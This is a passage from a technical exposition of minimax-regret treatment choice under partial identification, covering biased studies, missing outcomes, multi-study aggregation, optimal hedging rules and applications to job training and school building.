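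Stoye solved this problem in the 2012 paper that also limited how far groups can differ. The minimax-regret rule depends on how k compares with σ:

- If k is at most σ√(π/2), or about 1.25σ, the planner follows the sign of the estimate, as under the empirical success rule.
- If k is larger, the planner gives B to the share Φ(estimate/s), where s² = 2k²/π − σ².
- If k is so large that a study showing no effect would leave every target effect possible, the planner gives B to half the population whatever the data.

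### Where the threshold comes from

Take a state in which B is better for the target population. For a given γ, the most harmful value of τ is the highest one, γ + k. A planner who follows the sign of the estimate wrongly keeps A with probability Φ(−γ/σ), so

worst regret at γ = (γ + k) × Φ(−γ/σ)

States in which A is better are the mirror image. At γ = 0 the estimate is a coin toss and regret is k/2. Now raise γ slightly. The loss from a mistake grows one for one, and the planner makes that mistake half the time, which adds 1/2 per unit of γ. But mistakes also become rarer, by φ(0)/σ ≈ 0.4/σ per unit, and each one costs k. The slope at zero is therefore

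1/2 − 0.4k/σ

which is zero when k = σ√(π/2).

Below this threshold the slope is positive, so the worst state has a γ above zero. The same treatment is then better in both the study and the target, and the planner errs only through sampling error. As in an unbiased trial, following the sign is a best reply to an opponent who picks this state or its mirror image with equal probability. The opponent can't do better, because the logarithm of regret is concave in γ and regret therefore has a single peak. The rule is therefore minimax-regret. It doesn't depend on k, so a planner who is unsure whether the bias could be 0.02 or 0.06 need not decide, provided both are below 1.25σ.

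Above the threshold the slope is negative, and the rule performs worst when γ is slightly below zero and τ is well above zero. The study then favors the worse treatment on average, so the planner chooses that treatment more often than not.

No rule can get maximum regret below k/2, because at γ = 0 the data have the same distribution whether τ is k or −k. The planner can do no better than a rule whose maximum regret is k/2 at γ = 0 and no higher at any other γ.

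### How noise does the work of hedging

To achieve k/2, a rule's regret must have a slope of zero at γ = 0. For any rule, let the average share given B rise at rate r as γ rises through zero. The slope is then 1/2 − kr, so

r = 1/(2k)

With k = 0.05, the average share must rise by 10 percentage points for each percentage point that γ rises. The fractional formula U/(U − L) rises at this rate when the planner knows γ, because the interval then runs from γ − k to γ + k.

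Under the empirical success rule, the average share treated across repeated trials rises with γ at a rate of 0.4/σ. Each planner treats everyone or no one, but the average rises gradually because sampling error makes the sign of the estimate partly random. For a yes-or-no outcome with rates near one half, the share rises by 5.6 points per point of γ with 100 patients per arm, 10 points with 314 and 18 points with 1,000. With 100 patients per arm, sampling error already spreads the planner's choices more than the possible bias requires, and dividing the population as well would spread them further. With 1,000, the choices follow γ too closely.

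In *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, Yata (2023) interprets the share Φ(estimate/s) as the result of a randomized choice. The planner adds artificial noise to the estimate until its total standard error reaches k√(2/π), about 0.8k, and treats if the noisy estimate is positive, which happens with probability Φ(estimate/s). Yata explains that this helps because a planner with a precise estimate is too predictable, so an opponent can easily find a state in which the choice will almost surely be wrong.

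A planner with 1,000 patients per arm could get the same result by drawing 314 at random from each arm, discarding the rest and following the empirical success rule. Given the full estimate, the chance that such a subsample favours B is again Φ(estimate/s). This would be a poor way to analyse a trial, since the planner can calculate the share directly, but it shows that the smaller trial's advantage comes only from its noise.

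As with x-pox, a single lottery for the whole population has the same expected regret as dividing it between the treatments. A planner who refuses both can't improve on the empirical success rule by moving its cutoff away from zero, because this lowers the worst regret from one kind of mistake and raises it from the other. A possible bias in either direction is therefore no reason to require a bigger lead. Requiring statistical significance moves the cutoff a long way. With k = 0.05 and 1,000 patients per arm, a two-sided 5% test has a maximum regret of 0.060, more than twice the empirical success rule's 0.027.

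### What happens to the rule as the study grows

When k = 0.05, whether the planner can ignore the bias depends on the size of the trial. With 100 patients per arm, the threshold for k is about 0.089, so the planner can ignore it. With 1,000 per arm, the threshold is 0.028, and the planner has to hedge. If B leads by 0.03 in the larger trial, s is √(0.00159 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.033, and the planner gives B to a share Φ(0.91) of patients, or about 82%.

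The next table shows what happens to a planner who follows the sign regardless. The middle columns describe the state in which B is better and the rule does worst.

| Patients per arm | Study's effect γ | Target effect τ | Chance of wrongly keeping A | Maximum regret, empirical success rule | Lowest possible maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.021 | 0.071 | 38% | 0.027 | 0.027 |
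| 314 | 0 | 0.050 | 50% | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | −0.009 | 0.041 | 66% | 0.027 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | −0.010 | 0.040 | 91% | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| 100,000 | −0.005 | 0.045 | 98% | 0.044 | 0.025 |

Up to 314 patients per arm, the rule is optimal and more data lower its maximum regret. Beyond that, more data raise it, because the planner identifies the sign of γ more reliably and the worst states are those where τ has the opposite sign. As σ approaches zero, the planner will almost surely keep A even if γ is just below zero and τ is just below k. Maximum regret then approaches k, or 0.05, which is twice the optimum. The loss can't exceed k in this limit, because a τ with the opposite sign to γ must be smaller than k in magnitude.

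Manski and Tetenov call a rule near optimal if its maximum regret is at most ε. When the study may be biased by up to k, no rule meets this standard if ε is below k/2. If ε is at least k, the empirical success rule meets it in any sufficiently large trial. If ε is between k/2 and k, the rule may meet it in a moderate trial but fail in a larger one. With k = 0.05 and ε = 0.03, for example, the rule meets the standard at 100 and 1,000 patients per arm but fails at 10,000.

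Some of that regret is unavoidable, so it's also useful to compare the rule with the best achievable. *Epsilon-Minimax and Epsilon-Maximin Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) defines a rule as ε-minimax if its maximum risk is within ε of the lowest possible. By this measure, the empirical success rule is exactly optimal up to k = 1.25σ. Its maximum regret is above the optimum by 5% at k = 2σ, 16% at 3σ, 35% at 5σ and 59% at 10σ. It's fair to call the rule near optimal when the possible bias is up to about two standard errors, but this becomes misleading somewhere beyond three.

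Aradillas Fernández and colleagues test their algorithm on Stoye's problem because the exact answer is known. Above the threshold, the opponent's best strategy is to set γ to zero, where the data carry no information about τ. Every rule is then a best reply, including the empirical success rule and its opposite, so the planner can't find a good rule just by working out the worst prior and replying to it. The planner needs a best reply that gives the opponent no reason to move γ away from zero.

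#### Is the hedge worth it?

The optimal rule has lower maximum regret, but it can do worse than the empirical success rule when the trial is unbiased. Suppose an unbiased trial has 10,000 patients per arm and B's recovery rate is 0.03 higher than A's. The empirical success rule almost always chooses B. The optimal rule assigns an average of 23% of people to A, which loses about seven recoveries per thousand, but it lowers the worst case from 37 lost recoveries per thousand to 25. With 1,000 patients per arm, the worst case improves by only two per thousand, so few planners would find hedging worthwhile.

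A Bayesian planner who has no prior opinion about γ, and thinks the study is as likely to overstate the effect as to understate it by any given amount, expects τ to equal the estimate and so follows its sign however large k is. The case for hedging in large studies therefore depends on the planner being unwilling to assume this symmetry. A planner who suspects bias but can't tell its direction can reasonably be unwilling. If the planner knows the direction, for example because healthier patients volunteered for B, the range around γ should not be symmetric, and the planner should correct the estimate before applying any of these rules.

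The share of people given B, Φ(estimate/s), also never reaches 100%. If B leads by 0.06 in an enormous trial with k = 0.05, B is certainly better, but the rule still gives A to about 7% of people. Other rules with the same maximum regret avoid this.

### How large is k in practice?

The planner has to supply k, because it can't be estimated from the study's data. Montiel Olea and colleagues show how the planner might choose k for records, using a formula that Diegert, Masten and Poirier published in 2022. Suppose the effect is the same for everyone and the planner estimates it by regressing outcomes on treatment and recorded traits, but some unrecorded trait also influenced who got treated. The planner chooses a number r that compares selection into treatment on unrecorded traits with selection on recorded ones. The formula then gives k, the most that the true effect can differ from the estimate.

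The formula for k and the usual standard error of a regression coefficient share a factor that cancels when one divides them. With n people, and recorded traits that explain a share R² of the variation in treatment,

k/σ = √n × √(r²R²/(1 − R² − r²))

as long as r² is below 1 − R². If it isn't, k is infinite. Suppose recorded traits explain 10% of the variation in treatment. If r is 0.1, the planner can follow the sign of the estimate with up to about 1,400 people. If r is 0.5, so that unrecorded traits matter half as much as recorded ones, the limit is 40. With 5,000 records, k would be about 14 standard errors. Databases of medical or employment records often cover far more people than that, so a planner with even modest doubts about unrecorded traits will usually be well beyond the threshold.

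Researchers usually ask how large the bias in such a study would have to be to reverse the sign of the finding, and the answer is the size of the estimate. Montiel Olea and colleagues compare this with how large k would have to be before a planner needs to divide the population. If the estimate is half a standard error, a bias of 0.5σ is enough to reverse it, but the planner should still give everyone the leading treatment until k exceeds 1.25σ. The possibility that bias would overturn a weak finding is therefore not by itself a reason to divide the population, since sampling error could overturn it too.

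### When the planner should ignore the data

For any finite k, the share Φ(estimate/s) responds to the estimate, though it gets closer to one half as k grows. This changes if effects are bounded, as with a yes-or-no outcome, where τ must lie between −1 and 1. Suppose k is 1.2. For every γ between −0.2 and 0.2, τ could then be anything from −1 to 1. At each of these values of γ, the largest possible regret is one half if the average share given B is exactly 50%, and higher otherwise.

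With normally distributed estimates, the only rule with an average share of 50% for a whole range of γ gives B to half the population whatever the estimate. So the unique minimax-regret rule does not use the study's data. Kitagawa and colleagues make a similar point about the extreme case, in which the study's effect has no connection to the target's and the data are useless.

With k = 1.2, however, the data are still informative. An effect of 0.9 in the study would imply that τ is at least −0.3 and possibly as high as 1, and most people would want to lean heavily towards B. The minimax-regret planner doesn't, because any rule that leans towards B after a high estimate also leans a little, on average, when γ is close to zero, and this raises the maximum regret slightly above one half. The planner gives up large gains in some states to avoid that tiny increase. Someone who finds this unreasonable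 has a good argument for using a different criterion, or for thinking harder about what k could be.

### Missing outcomes in small trials

Stoye's 2007 paper on missing outcomes, which gives the m/2 floor on maximum regret, also shows what the planner should do with a finite sample, without using the bell-curve approximation.

In this model, a share m of the population can never enter the study, for instance because they refuse to enrol. The study assigns subjects to A and B in equal numbers or by fair coin tosses, and the outcome is yes-or-no. As with dropouts, τ then lies within m of (1 − m)γ.

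Below some value of m, the planner ignores the missing people and follows the rule for complete data, which with equal arms is the empirical success rule. To find the cutoff, imagine tossing a fair coin once for each observed subject, and let D be the average distance between the number of heads and half the number of tosses. The planner can ignore the missing people if

m ≤ 1/(2D + 1)

The same slope argument gives this result, with D in place of 0.4/σ. With 100 observed subjects per arm, D is 5.6 and the cutoff is about 8%, which matches the bell-curve formula. With 10 per arm the cutoff is 22%, and with 1,000 it is 2.7%.

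Once m exceeds the cutoff, the best rule's maximum regret is exactly m/2, the same as with unlimited data. So for any given m, adding subjects beyond some sample size doesn't lower maximum regret.

| Share missing | Lowest maximum regret with unlimited data | Observed subjects per arm that are enough to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 13 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 64 |
| 5% | 0.025 | 284 |
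| 2% | 0.01 | 1,886 |

Stoye calls this unexpected from an econometrician's point of view, because in most problems more data always help at least a little. It happens because, beyond these sample sizes, the opponent's best strategy is to make the two treatments equally good among the observed people, so their outcomes give no information about which treatment is better overall. More data would still help in other states, but a planner with 20% missing who judges a study by its maximum regret should spend any money left after the first 26 subjects on reaching the missing people.

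A planner who keeps using the empirical success rule beyond the cutoff again does worse as the study grows. With 5% missing, the rule's maximum regret is about 0.027 with 100 observed subjects per arm and 0.033 with 4,000. The limit that Manski and Tetenov gave for patients unlike those in the trial comes to 0.061 for the smaller trial and 0.052 for the larger one. Both limits are well above the rule's maximum regret, but the limit falls as the trial grows while the maximum regret rises.

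#### Mixing two rules

If more than half the population is missing, the planner applies the earlier fractional formula for missing outcomes to the sample lead. Between this region and the cutoff, the minimax-regret planner mixes that formula with the rule for complete data.

Suppose 20% of the population is missing and the study observes 20 people per arm, of whom 13 recover on B and 10 on A. The observed lead is 0.15, as in the dropout trial, so the formula again assigns 80% of the population to B. The empirical success rule assigns everyone to B. The optimal mixture of the two puts a weight of roughly 30% on the empirical success rule, so about 86% of the population gets B. With 100 people per arm and the same lead, that weight is practically zero and 80% of the population gets B.

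The mixture is needed because a share can't go below 0% or above 100%. In a small study, the observed lead varies so much that the formula often hits these limits. The average share then rises too slowly with γ, and adding some of the more responsive rule restores the required rate. In a large study, the lead varies less, so the formula rarely hits the limits.

#### When nobody knows how many are missing

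If the planner knows only a range for m, Stoye shows that the optimal rule is to act as if m were at the top of the range. This is easy to accept when the range is 5% to 10%. But if the planner can't rule out that the study represents nobody in the target population, m could be 100%, and the optimal rule is to give B to half the population regardless of the results. Savage and Manski criticised maximin for producing rules that ignore the data. Minimax regret can do the same in a realistic problem, so Stoye concludes that this criticism may not be the most compelling reason to prefer it to maximin. The planner can avoid ignoring the data only by justifying some upper limit on m.

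These exact results all assume that people go missing before the study assigns treatments. They don't cover patients who drop out because of side effects, as some may have done in the earlier trial with 20% dropout. With that kind of dropout, the number of patients observed in each arm is random and depends on how people respond to the treatment. Stoye left the general finite-sample problem unsolved because the calculation becomes extremely complicated.

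## What changes with several studies, and is there one best rule?

A planner who relies on one possibly biased study has little basis for choosing k. Several studies from different places help, because some of those places resemble the planner's own more than others. Researchers usually combine studies by meta-analysis, which describes how effects vary across studies. Manski objected in 2020 that clinicians treat populations of patients, not populations of studies. The economists Takuya Ishihara and Toru Kitagawa took up his point in *Evidence Aggregation for Treatment Choice*. Their planner must choose a policy for a country that has had no trial, using estimates and standard errors from trials elsewhere.

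The planner measures how countries differ in traits such as unemployment and combines the differences into a single distance. The key assumption is that the true effects in two countries differ by at most a constant C times the distance between them.

Suppose for a moment that the planner knows the effects in two other countries exactly. One country is one unit away and has an effect of 0.02. The other is two units away in the opposite direction and has an effect of 0.09. If C is 0.05, the nearer country places the planner's own effect between −0.03 and 0.07, and the farther one places it between −0.01 and 0.19. Both must hold, so the identified interval runs from −0.01 to 0.07. In general,

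lower end = highest value of (study's effect − C × distance)

upper end = lowest value of (study's effect + C × distance)

The minimax-regret share for this interval is 0.07/0.08, or about 88%. Using the nearer country alone, it would be 70%.

### Weighing near studies against precise ones

Real estimates contain sampling error. Ishihara and Kitagawa consider a planner who computes a weighted average of the estimates and gives everyone B if it is positive. Let s be the standard error of this average, and b the most by which differences between countries can shift it. The shift acts like a threshold, as it did when the planner blended estimates for different groups, so

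maximum regret = s × G(b/s)

where G is the function from Tetenov's calculation for a planner who favours one treatment.

Suppose a small study one unit away has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and a larger study two units away has one of 2.5 points. The best weights depend on C.

| C, in points per unit of distance | Weight on the near, noisy study | Weight on the far, precise study | Maximum regret, in points |
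|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 0.38 |
| 1 | 43% | 57% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 1.38 |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 1.73 |

If C is zero, the treatment has the same effect in all countries and only precision matters. At C = 3, the far study gets no weight. A planner who kept the weights of 20% and 80% at C = 3 would have a maximum regret of almost 3 points.

These weights also differ from the ones that give the most accurate estimate. At C = 1, the average with the smallest worst-case mean squared error puts only 26% on the near study. Mean squared error squares the bias, so a small bias adds almost nothing to it. Maximum regret, however, rises by about 0.23 points for each extra point of bias, starting from zero bias, and by about 0.17 for each extra point of standard error. Using the more accurate estimate raises maximum regret by only 3% in this example, but by about 40% in some of Ishihara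 and Kitagawa's simulations.

### The hardest pair of states

The weighted average is a natural thing to compute, but a planner might do better with something more complicated. Yata found the best rule of any kind for a broad class of problems that includes this one. The data must be normally distributed, and the set of possible states must meet two conditions. Any mixture of two possible states is possible, and so is the mirror image of any possible state, in which every effect has the opposite sign. (A planner who knows that the policy can't do harm violates the mirror condition.)

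As in the earlier games, the opponent picks a state in which B is better and tosses a coin between it and its mirror image. The planner's best reply is to add up the estimates, weighting each one by its expected value in that state divided by its variance, and to choose B if the sum is positive. Let ε be the number of standard errors by which the expected sum differs from zero. The planner then errs with probability Φ(−ε). For each ε, Yata finds the largest possible effect in the target population, ω(ε), given that the signal in the data is no stronger than ε. The opponent's best choice maximises

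ω(ε) × Φ(−ε)

A larger ε allows a larger loss but makes errors rarer. This trade-off determines the hardest one-dimensional problem, which includes only the states on the line between a state and its mirror image. Yata proves that this problem has a solution whose regret is no higher in any other possible state. That solution is therefore minimax-regret for the full problem, and it uses the data only through one weighted sum.

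In the country example, the hardest state has an effect of τ in the planner's own country, which shrinks by C per unit of distance until it reaches zero. Each study's weight is proportional to

(τ − C × distance)/variance

With C = 1, the opponent sets τ at 2.49 points. The effects in the two studies are then 1.49 and 0.49 points, and their weights are in the ratio 1.49/25 to 0.49/6.25, or 43 to 57. With C = 3, τ is about 4.8 points. The far study, two units away, would then show no effect in either state, so the planner ignores it.

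As C grows, the opponent chooses states that leave less signal in the studies. Let k be C times the distance to the nearest study. Once k exceeds about 1.25 standard errors of that study, the hardest state is one where every study's true effect is zero but the effect in the planner's own country is k. As with one study, the data then can't distinguish this state from its mirror image, where the effect is −k, so every rule is a best reply. To pick a rule that also works in all other states, Yata takes the limit of the weights as the signal shrinks to zero. In that limit only the nearest study has any weight, so the planner uses that study alone and treats a share Φ(estimate/s) of the population, which is Stoye's one-study formula with s defined as it is there. In the example this happens when C exceeds about 6.3 points per unit.

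With one study, the planner doesn't need to know k as long as it is below the threshold. With several studies, this robustness disappears because C changes the weights even when the planner treats everyone the same.

It seems wrong to ignore good studies. In the opening example, the far country's effect of 0.09 raised the lower end of the interval from −0.03 to −0.01. A planner with practically unlimited data who follows the one-study formula gives B to 69% of people instead of 88%, and the largest possible regret at those effects is about 0.022 instead of 0.009. The formula is still minimax-regret because its maximum regret, 0.025, occurs when both studies show no effect, and the criterion doesn't penalize smaller regrets at other effects. Montiel Olea and colleagues argue that whether optimal rules should approach the known-interval solution depends on how one defines the limit of the problem.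 That may settle the mathematical question, but a planner with strong evidence from the farther country still has a reason to use it.

### Job training and village schools

Ishihara and Kitagawa apply their method to 14 estimates of how job training affects employment, from randomised trials in eight countries. They ask whether Japan, Britain and Peru should have offered training to women aged 25 or over in 2010. Their distance measure combines sex, age group, OECD membership, economic growth and unemployment.

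They choose C by leaving out one estimate at a time, choosing the treatment from the others, and finding which C would have produced the highest welfare according to the estimate left out. This gives a C of 2.5 percentage points per unit of distance, with which the rule predicts the sign of the omitted estimate in 11 of 14 cases. They acknowledge that no theory justifies picking C this way, and the minimax result takes C as given.

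If training costs $1,500 per person and a job pays $30,000 a year, training must raise employment by 5 percentage points to pay for itself. The weighted estimates are 5.9 points for Japan, 7.8 for Britain and 1.8 for Peru, so the planner trains people only in Japan and Britain. In all three cases, the possible bias from the nearest study is under 0.7 standard errors, well below the level at which the planner should divide the population. The recommendations stay the same for any C of at least 2 points.

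The Japanese result is fragile in other ways. More than 60% of the weight falls on one American estimate of 7.1 points, with a standard error of 4.6. The weights that minimise mean squared error would give an estimate of 4.6 points, just under the cost. The result also depends on the choice of distance, since a planner who cared more about unemployment than about OECD membership might find a different study nearest. The method also does not account for publication bias, although journals may be more likely to print favourable results.

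Yata studies a school-building programme in Burkina Faso. The education ministry scored 293 low-enrolment villages, ranked them within each department, and chose the top half for new schools, 132 of which were built between 2005 and 2008. Yata asks whether to build in the 20% of unselected villages that came closest to the cutoff. No village below the cutoff received a school, so the data don't show how these villages would do with one. Yata assumes that average enrolment, with or without a school, changes by at most C for each point of the score. Under this assumption, enrolment in the villages just above the cutoff limits how much a school could achieve just below it.

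Yata accounts for cost using a benchmark from an Indonesian programme, $83.77 per extra child enrolled. A school costs $4,758 and a village has about 416 children, so a school is worth building if it raises enrolment by at least 4,758/(416 × 83.77), or 13.7 percentage points. With the cost included, the minimax-regret planner does not build for any C below 0.6 in the range Yata considers, and mixes building and not building for higher values. Without the cost, the planner builds whenever C is below 0.6.

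Most regression methods would have led to a different choice. Enrolment was 49% in selected villages and 26% in the others. Polynomial curves of degree one to five, fitted to each side of the cutoff and extended below it, all gave an estimated gain above the cost. These estimates depend on the shape of the fitted curve where there are no data. Yata calculates that decisions based on them have a much higher maximum regret if the planner knows only C.

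The minimax-regret rule relies on very little data, however. At C = 0.5 it compares the average enrolment of the villages under consideration with that of a single village, the one just above the cutoff, where the survey covered perhaps 80 children. The data also provide only a lower limit for C, estimated at 0.149 from the steepest observed slopes, and can't show how steeply enrolment would vary among schools that nobody has built. Yata therefore tries a range of values, and the recommendation against building holds for values up to four times the estimated lower limit. If the planner assumes C = 0.3 and the true value is higher, the rule still does noticeably better than one based on the most accurate estimate.

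### Why no rule is ruled out

Admissibility is a weaker criterion than minimax regret. A rule is admissible unless some other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. When the data identify the effect and the estimate is normally distributed, only cutoff rules based on the estimate are admissible. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that under partial identification every rule is admissible, so a planner cannot use this criterion to eliminate bad rules.

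This includes absurd rules, such as adopting B only if A did better in the study. The proof is easiest to follow with one study, whose true effect γ lies within k of the target effect τ. Suppose another rule does at least as well as the absurd one in every state. For any γ between −k and k, τ could be positive or negative. If the other rule gave B to more people on average at that γ, it would do worse when τ is negative, and if it gave B to fewer, it would do worse when τ is positive. Both rules must therefore give B to the same average share of people at every γ in this range. With normally distributed estimates, only identical rules can do that, so no different rule does at least as well as the absurd one in every state.

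The theorem holds for any nonzero k, however small. It relies on the normal distribution, under which any estimate can occur whatever the true effect. Montiel Olea and colleagues give a counterexample in which the estimate and τ are both always within 1 of γ, so an estimate above 2 proves that B is better. Always giving B to half the population then does worse than giving it to everyone after an estimate above 2, to no one after an estimate below −2, and to half otherwise.

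They also see an encouraging side to the theorem, since every procedure that econometricians have proposed for these problems does better than its rivals in some states. But so does the absurd rule, which does better than the empirical success rule when the study and the target population have effects of opposite sign, and much worse when both effects are large and positive. A planner needs a way to trade off these states, which admissibility doesn't provide.

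### Infinitely many optimal rules

Minimax regret eliminates the absurd rule, but it doesn't always leave just one rule. When k is above 1.25σ, the lowest possible maximum regret is k/2, whether there is one study or several with a single nearest one. A rule can achieve this only if the average share given B is one half when γ is zero and rises there at the rate of 1/(2k) found earlier. Stoye's formula is one of many rules that achieve it.

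Montiel Olea and colleagues propose a simpler one. The planner picks a number ρ and gives B to

- nobody if the estimate is below −ρ
- everybody if the estimate is above ρ
- a share of (estimate + ρ)/(2ρ) if it is in between.

The share rises at a rate of 1/(2ρ) while the estimate is between −ρ and ρ, and doesn't change outside that range. When γ is zero, the estimate falls inside the range with probability 2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1. The average share therefore rises at that probability divided by 2ρ. Setting this equal to 1/(2k) gives

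ρ = k × (2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1)

The equation has a positive solution ρ only if k is above 1.25σ, and ρ is always smaller than k. For the earlier trial with 1,000 patients per arm, σ is 0.0224, and k = 0.05 gives ρ ≈ 0.0485.

| B's lead in the trial | Share given B, Stoye's formula | Share given B, piecewise linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 62% | 60% |
| 0.03 | 82% | 81% |
| 0.05 | 94% | 100% |
| 0.06 | 97% | 100% |

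A planner can also average the two shares in any proportion. The regret of the mixture is the same weighted average of the two regrets, so it can't exceed k/2 either, and there are infinitely many optimal rules.

None of them is a plain cutoff. With a cutoff at zero, the average share rises too fast, and moving the cutoff away from zero only raises the worst regret. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove the same for a cutoff on any weighted sum of several studies' estimates, if the ends of the identified interval move smoothly as the studies' effects move away from zero.

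That proviso matters when two studies are equally near. Suppose that both have a standard error of σ, and that the effects in any two of the three populations differ by at most σ. With equal weights, the standard error of the average is 0.71σ, which is too precise for a cutoff to be optimal; it should be about 0.8σ. Under Ishihara and Kitagawa's formula, a planner who wants to treat everyone alike puts 76% of the weight on one study and 24% on the other, although the two are equally good. The uneven weighting deliberately gives up some precision, and the added noise takes the place of a lottery. This cutoff rule has the lowest maximum regret of any rule.

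When cutoffs aren't optimal, restricting the planner to them still raises maximum regret only slightly if the bias is moderate. The percentages given earlier for the empirical success rule, such as 5% at k = 2σ, are also upper limits on this increase with several studies. The increase is always below 100%.

### Choosing among the optimal rules

All the optimal rules are equally good for a planner who truly has minimax-regret preferences. For anyone else, having several is awkward, because two planners with the same data, assumptions and criterion can treat different shares of people. Montiel Olea and colleagues find gaps of up to about 10 percentage points using numbers based on the job-training trials. Opocher stresses that guarantees on maximum regret apply to the procedure, not to the recommendation it gives for one sample. A planner could therefore look at the data, pick whichever optimal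 rule gives the politically convenient share, and defend the choice by citing a theorem that the rule is optimal. Committing to a rule in advance prevents this, but the planner still needs a reason for choosing one.

Dividing a population is inconvenient, and many people think it unfair. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that the piecewise linear rule divides the population over the narrowest range of estimates among all optimal rules that depend on the same weighted sum, treat A and B symmetrically, and have a share that rises fastest near zero. Every such rule must have the same average responsiveness when γ is zero. Estimates near zero are then the most likely, so a rule that rose from 0% to 100% over a narrower range would respond too strongly. Among rules that use the same range, the straight line spreads the rise most evenly.

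Without the condition about symmetry and shape, a planner could avoid splitting people between treatments by using meaningless digits of the estimate as a lottery. For example, if the formula calls for giving 81% of people B, the planner could give everybody B when the sixth and seventh decimals of the estimate are 80 or lower. Everyone would get the same treatment and the regret would be almost the same, but no planner could defend this rule in public.

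The piecewise linear rule is also easier to explain. With one study, the estimated identified interval runs from the study's estimate minus k to that estimate plus k. Since ρ is below k, the planner divides the population only if this interval contains zero. Under Stoye's formula, the planner keeps some people on the treatment that looks worse, however strong the results are.

The second argument for the rule concerns its regret away from the worst case. Montiel Olea and colleagues fix the study's true effect γ and find the highest regret over every τ compatible with that γ, which they call profiled regret. The next table gives profiled regret for k = 0.05 and 1,000 patients per arm, in lost recoveries per thousand people.

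| Study's true effect γ | Stoye's formula | Piecewise linear rule | Empirical success rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 24 | 24 | 27 |
| 0.05 | 10.5 | 8.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.08 | 2.9 | 1.1 | about 0 |

The piecewise linear rule does at least as well as Stoye's formula at every γ, and Montiel Olea and colleagues prove this for a wide range of k and σ. Profiled regret also eliminates the rule that gives B to half the population regardless of the data, which ordinary admissibility can't do.

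The last column weakens the case for either hedging rule, though. The empirical success rule is slightly worse when γ is near zero and far better when γ is large. A planner who uses profiled regret to choose between optimal rules cares about losses outside the worst case, and so might reasonably give up two recoveries per thousand in the worst case to use the empirical success rule.

### How much hidden bias a finding can withstand

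The piecewise linear rule also gives a way to judge studies based on records. The usual breakdown point of such a study, the bias that could reverse the sign of its finding, is the size of the estimate. Montiel Olea and colleagues ask instead how large k could be before no optimal rule they know of gives everyone the leading treatment. Because the piecewise linear rule divides the population least often, it gives the highest limit. Everybody gets the leading treatment if the estimate is at least ρ, so the limit comes from setting ρ equal to the estimate and solving for k:

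k = estimate/(2Φ(estimate/σ) − 1)

| Estimate, in standard errors | Bias that could reverse its sign | Bias up to which everyone gets the leading treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.10 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.01 |

With Stoye's formula, the limit would be 1.25 standard errors no matter how large the estimate was. The piecewise linear rule, by contrast, takes the strength of the finding into account.

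The two limits are far apart for weak findings and nearly the same for strong ones. In the earlier example, where recorded traits explain 10% of the variation in treatment, k is about 2.4 standard errors with 5,000 people and r = 0.1. The planner then gives everybody the leading treatment only if its lead is at least 2.3 standard errors, which is a higher bar than a conventional significance test. But if the new treatment leads by one standard error, a planner who relies on the test keeps everyone on the old treatment, while a planner using the piecewise linear rule gives the new one to about 72% of people.

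## How are estimated bounds used in large samples and across groups?

The exact rules for several studies require conditions, such as normally distributed estimates, that many problems don't meet. In those cases, a planner can instead estimate the two ends of the identified interval and decide as if the estimates were exact, which Manski calls "as-if optimization".

Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2022), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, show that this shortcut can waste information even when every study is large. With several studies, each end of the interval is the tightest limit from any of them. When two limits are nearly equal, sampling error can change which one is used, and the shortcut doesn't account for this.

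### Averaging the worst case

When the planner knows the interval and must treat everyone alike, maximum regret is −L for B and U for A, or zero where that number is negative. Christensen and colleagues repeat this calculation many times:

- Draw a set of true study effects from the posterior distribution. For large studies, this can be a normal distribution centred on the estimates, with their standard errors. A bootstrap, which re-estimates the effects from random resamples of the data, also works.
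- Work out the interval for that draw, and the maximum regret of A and of B.
- Average each treatment's maximum regret over all the draws, and choose the treatment with the lower average.

Here is an invented example with studies from three regions. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.03.

| Region | Estimated effect | Largest possible difference from the planner's region | Lower limit | Upper limit |
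|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | +0.04 | 0.15 | −0.11 | +0.19 |
| East | +0.04 | 0.15 | −0.11 | +0.19 |
| West | −0.10 | 0.20 | −0.30 | +0.10 |

The estimated interval runs from −0.11 to +0.10. Under the shortcut, the planner could lose 0.11 by choosing B and 0.10 by choosing A, so the planner keeps A.

In the draws, the lower limits from North and East vary independently, and the planner always uses the higher one. The higher of two independent normal variables with the same mean and standard error exceeds that mean by 0.56 standard errors on average, or about 0.017 here. B's average maximum regret is therefore about 0.093, while A's stays close to 0.10, so the planner chooses B. If East had no study, the lower limit would average −0.11 and both methods would keep A.

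The planner raises the higher of the two estimates, whereas a statistician correcting for bias would lower it, because it is too high on average if the true limits from North and East are equal. The adjustments differ because the statistician averages over the samples that a fixed truth could produce, while the planner averages over the truths that could have produced the observed sample, treating all nearby truths as equally plausible. A planner who was sure that North and East respond identically would draw one effect for both. The lower limit would then average −0.11 again, and the planner would choose A.

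The disagreement also arises with real data. Christensen and colleagues took the job-training trials that Ishihara and Kitagawa combined and asked whether Germany should have offered training to young people in 2010. For young men, an American trial put the lower limit at −0.319 and a Brazilian one at −0.330, a gap of about a third of a typical standard error. Germany would not offer them training under the shortcut but would under the averaging rule. For young women, the relevant limits are further apart, and training is the choice under both methods.

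The case is fragile, though. Christensen and colleagues let effects differ by 25 percentage points per unit of distance, ten times Ishihara and Kitagawa's figure, because otherwise the estimated interval was empty, meaning that the highest lower limit was above the lowest upper limit. Sampling error or an overly strict assumption can produce an empty interval. The looser assumption allows training to cut employment by 32 points, which few people would consider realistic.

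### In what sense is the averaging rule optimal?

Like Hirano and Porter, Christensen and colleagues let the truth vary within a few standard errors of a fixed point as the sample grows. For each nearby truth, they compute

expected maximum regret of the treatment chosen − lowest maximum regret available to a planner who knows the study effects

and add this up over all nearby truths with equal weight. A rule is optimal if no other rule has a smaller total, whatever the fixed point.

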